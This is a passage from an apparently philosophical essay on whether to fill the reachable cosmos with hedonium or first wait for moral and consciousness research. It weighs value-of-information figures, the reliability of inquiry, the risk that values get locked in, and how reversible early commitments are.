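The size of the cosmos is a large part of the case for hedonium, but it also strengthens the case for doing research before choosing. The gain of 799 applies to each solar system within reach, while the resources needed for research don't grow in the same way. Even if the research used up a whole solar system, that would be one out of roughly 2 × 10²¹.

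Raising only the value that hedonism assigns to hedonium, by contrast, shortens the wait that can be justified. If hedonium were worth a million on hedonism instead of 10,000, finding out would still gain her 799, because she would make hedonium anyway and the answer helps only if that is a mistake. That gain would be 0.4% of the total, which justifies waiting about 20 million years instead of more than a billion.

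Suppose the other 80% of her credence is in the bounded rival, whose limit is 10 for the whole cosmos. Learning the truth would then gain her only 8, however many galaxies there are, while each galaxy lost by waiting reduces the hedonist's total. If she maximizes expected choiceworthiness, she shouldn't wait even a millionth of a second. This is the same fanaticism that led her to fill the cosmos with hedonium even when her credence in hedonism was tiny. But if she moves just one percentage point of credence from the bounded rival to the linear pluralist view, that justifies a wait of about 25 million years for a certain answer.

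### When the evidence is weak

Moral arguments rarely give certainty, so suppose instead that the inquiry has a 90% chance of pointing to the true theory, whichever that is. It then has a 74% chance of pointing to pluralism, in which case her credence in hedonism will fall to 2.7% and she will build the civilization. If it points to hedonism, her credence in hedonism will rise to 69% and she will make hedonium.

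| Reliability of the inquiry | Value of finding out | Share of resources worth giving up |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 799 | 28.5% |
| 90% | 519 | 20.6% |
| 75% | 100 | 4.8% |
| 70% | 0 | 0% |

At 70% reliability, a finding in favour of pluralism would lower her credence only to 9.7%, just above the break-even credence of 9.1%, so she would make hedonium whatever she found. The foundation's figures fall similarly, from 27% of the budget to 18.5%, 2.9% and nothing at the same levels of reliability. But two independent inquiries that were each 70% reliable and both pointed to pluralism would lower her credence to 4.4%, enough to change her decision.

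It is hard to know how reliable moral inquiry is. MacAskill and colleagues suggest looking at how often past study has changed people's minds, though they admit that some of those changes may have been overreactions. They are optimistic about progress in ethics. They estimate that the world spends less than 0.05% of its output on the question of what we ought to do, and they cite Mill's influence on women's suffrage and Singer's on the animal rights movement. Mill and Singer show that philosophers can change the world, but their influence is weaker evidence that philosophers can find the truth. As Forethought points out, people judge past values by modern ones, so they naturally see history as progress towards their own views.

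There may also be no moral truth to find. If moral claims depend on people's attitudes, she could treat her 20% as the chance that she would become a hedonist after long reflection. Forethought expects advanced AI to let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years. But it doubts that people who start with different intuitions and choose different ways of reflecting would reach the same view, so the inquiry might settle the question only for her.

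Evidence about consciousness may be easier to get than evidence about hedonism, because scientists can test some predictions of their theories of consciousness, though they agree on little so far. Suppose the design has a 15% chance of working, as in the earlier example, and that this chance doesn't depend on which moral theory is true. Her best choice without further evidence is then the civilization, worth 802. Learning both whether hedonism is true and whether the design works would be worth about 300. Learning only whether the design works would be worth about 180, or 60% as much. So it could be worth waiting for consciousness research even if ethics never makes progress.

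But a favourable result would return her to the first example, where hedonium has the higher expected choiceworthiness and an 80% chance of being a mistake. If the science advances quickly and the ethics doesn't, she may be able to make hedonium long before she knows whether she should.

### Who will act on the answer

A million-year inquiry is useful only if someone is still free to act on the result. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) warns that people could lock in their values within our lifetimes. A government could train an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, to uphold a constitution, and put it in charge of the police and the army. The government could store copies of the original system and reload them to check that later versions hadn't drifted. Rulers might also live indefinitely, design their successors to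 agree with them, or alter their own minds so that no argument could change their beliefs.

MacAskill (2025) adds in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* that a short period of entrenched power can turn into a longer one. Rulers therefore wouldn't need to start with a permanent system.

This risk could easily matter more than the loss of galaxies. If the fixed values led to a future worth almost nothing, a 1% chance of that would be as bad for her as losing 1% of the galaxies, which Ord estimates would take 50 million years. Bostrom similarly argues that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential) by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. In the running example, if waiting to be certain of the answer carried more than about a 29% risk of a future worth almost nothing, she would do better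 to make hedonium now.

Even people who were free to act on the answer might not want to. Forethought suspects that people today would most commonly dismiss such reflection as senseless, assume it wouldn't change their views, or see their idealized self as undesirably alien. Even if the idealized self could explain its reasons, Forethought thinks people would often be unmoved, just as a Sumerian priest would be unmoved by a case for online privacy. Some might avoid learning a moral truth that would require sacrifices. Greater wealth might make people more generous, but billionaires currently give away only about 6% of what their fortunes could earn, and people who control galaxies might want them as collectors' items.

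Suppose the people in charge after the inquiry would either act on the truth or ignore it and build civilizations everywhere. Waiting is then better than making hedonium now only if they are more than 60% likely to act on the truth. That is a demanding condition, so someone who distrusts her successors might decide to act first. But a pluralist with the same distrust would hurry to build civilizations before the hedonists could stop her. MacAskill and colleagues also point out that every past generation has committed grave wrongs because of false moral views, and that it would be very surprising if ours were the first to have even broadly the right ones. It seems better to try to make later decision-makers more trustworthy than to decide for them.

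### Trials and permanent commitments

Much of the loss from making hedonium too early comes from not being able to undo it. If she could later turn hedonium into a civilization while losing 5% of the resources, making hedonium now and switching if pluralism turned out to be true would be worth 0.2 × 10,000 + 0.8 × 950 = 2,760, close to the 2,800 from learning the truth first.

Converting one solar system could be reversible in this sense, provided that people outside it could stop the process and use the matter for something else. They could learn what resources it takes to make hedonium and whether the machinery is stable. They would learn much less about whether hedonium feels anything, since it can't report its experiences, and nothing about whether pleasure is all that matters. They would probably learn more from a trial with happy digital minds that could talk. If the design went wrong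 and caused suffering, stopping the trial would limit the harm but wouldn't undo it.

Converting most of the cosmos to hedonium could not be fully reversed. The energy already used would be gone, and hedonium could not reconsider, because it would have no memory or ability to plan. If nobody else remained, nobody could reverse the decision. Even if people remained on Earth, distance would prevent them from reversing some of the conversion. Ord calculates that once a spacecraft is more than halfway to the edge of the reachable universe, no signal from it can ever get back. An order to stop also can't get to a galaxy that has moved out of reach.

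Building the civilization first would keep more options open, since its members could continue the inquiry and make hedonium later. But they might refuse to let anyone dismantle their homes, so she would do better to leave most of the matter unused in the meantime.

Spacecraft could also leave before the inquiry ended, with instructions to claim distant galaxies but not convert them. A light-speed message sent a million years later would still reach about 99.98% of the galaxies reachable today. Settlers in the rest would have to decide for themselves. Leaving early would avoid most of the loss from waiting, but over millions of years the settlers' values might change, and they might ignore the message.

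Early settlement could also determine who controls the future. According to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, a country or company that seized the solar system's unclaimed resources could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority. The paper therefore recommends delaying decisions about how to govern space and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. For example, a treaty that divided the galaxies between hedonists and pluralists could expire before either side converted its share.

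In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) thinks committing to any particular vision of the future today would be a great mistake. He proposes aiming instead for "viatopia", a condition in which society can guide itself towards the best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. He suggests that such a society would probably have very little existential risk, room for many moral views, and careful ways of making major decisions. Hedonium would remain an option, and people could keep debating it for millions of years and lose little by waiting.
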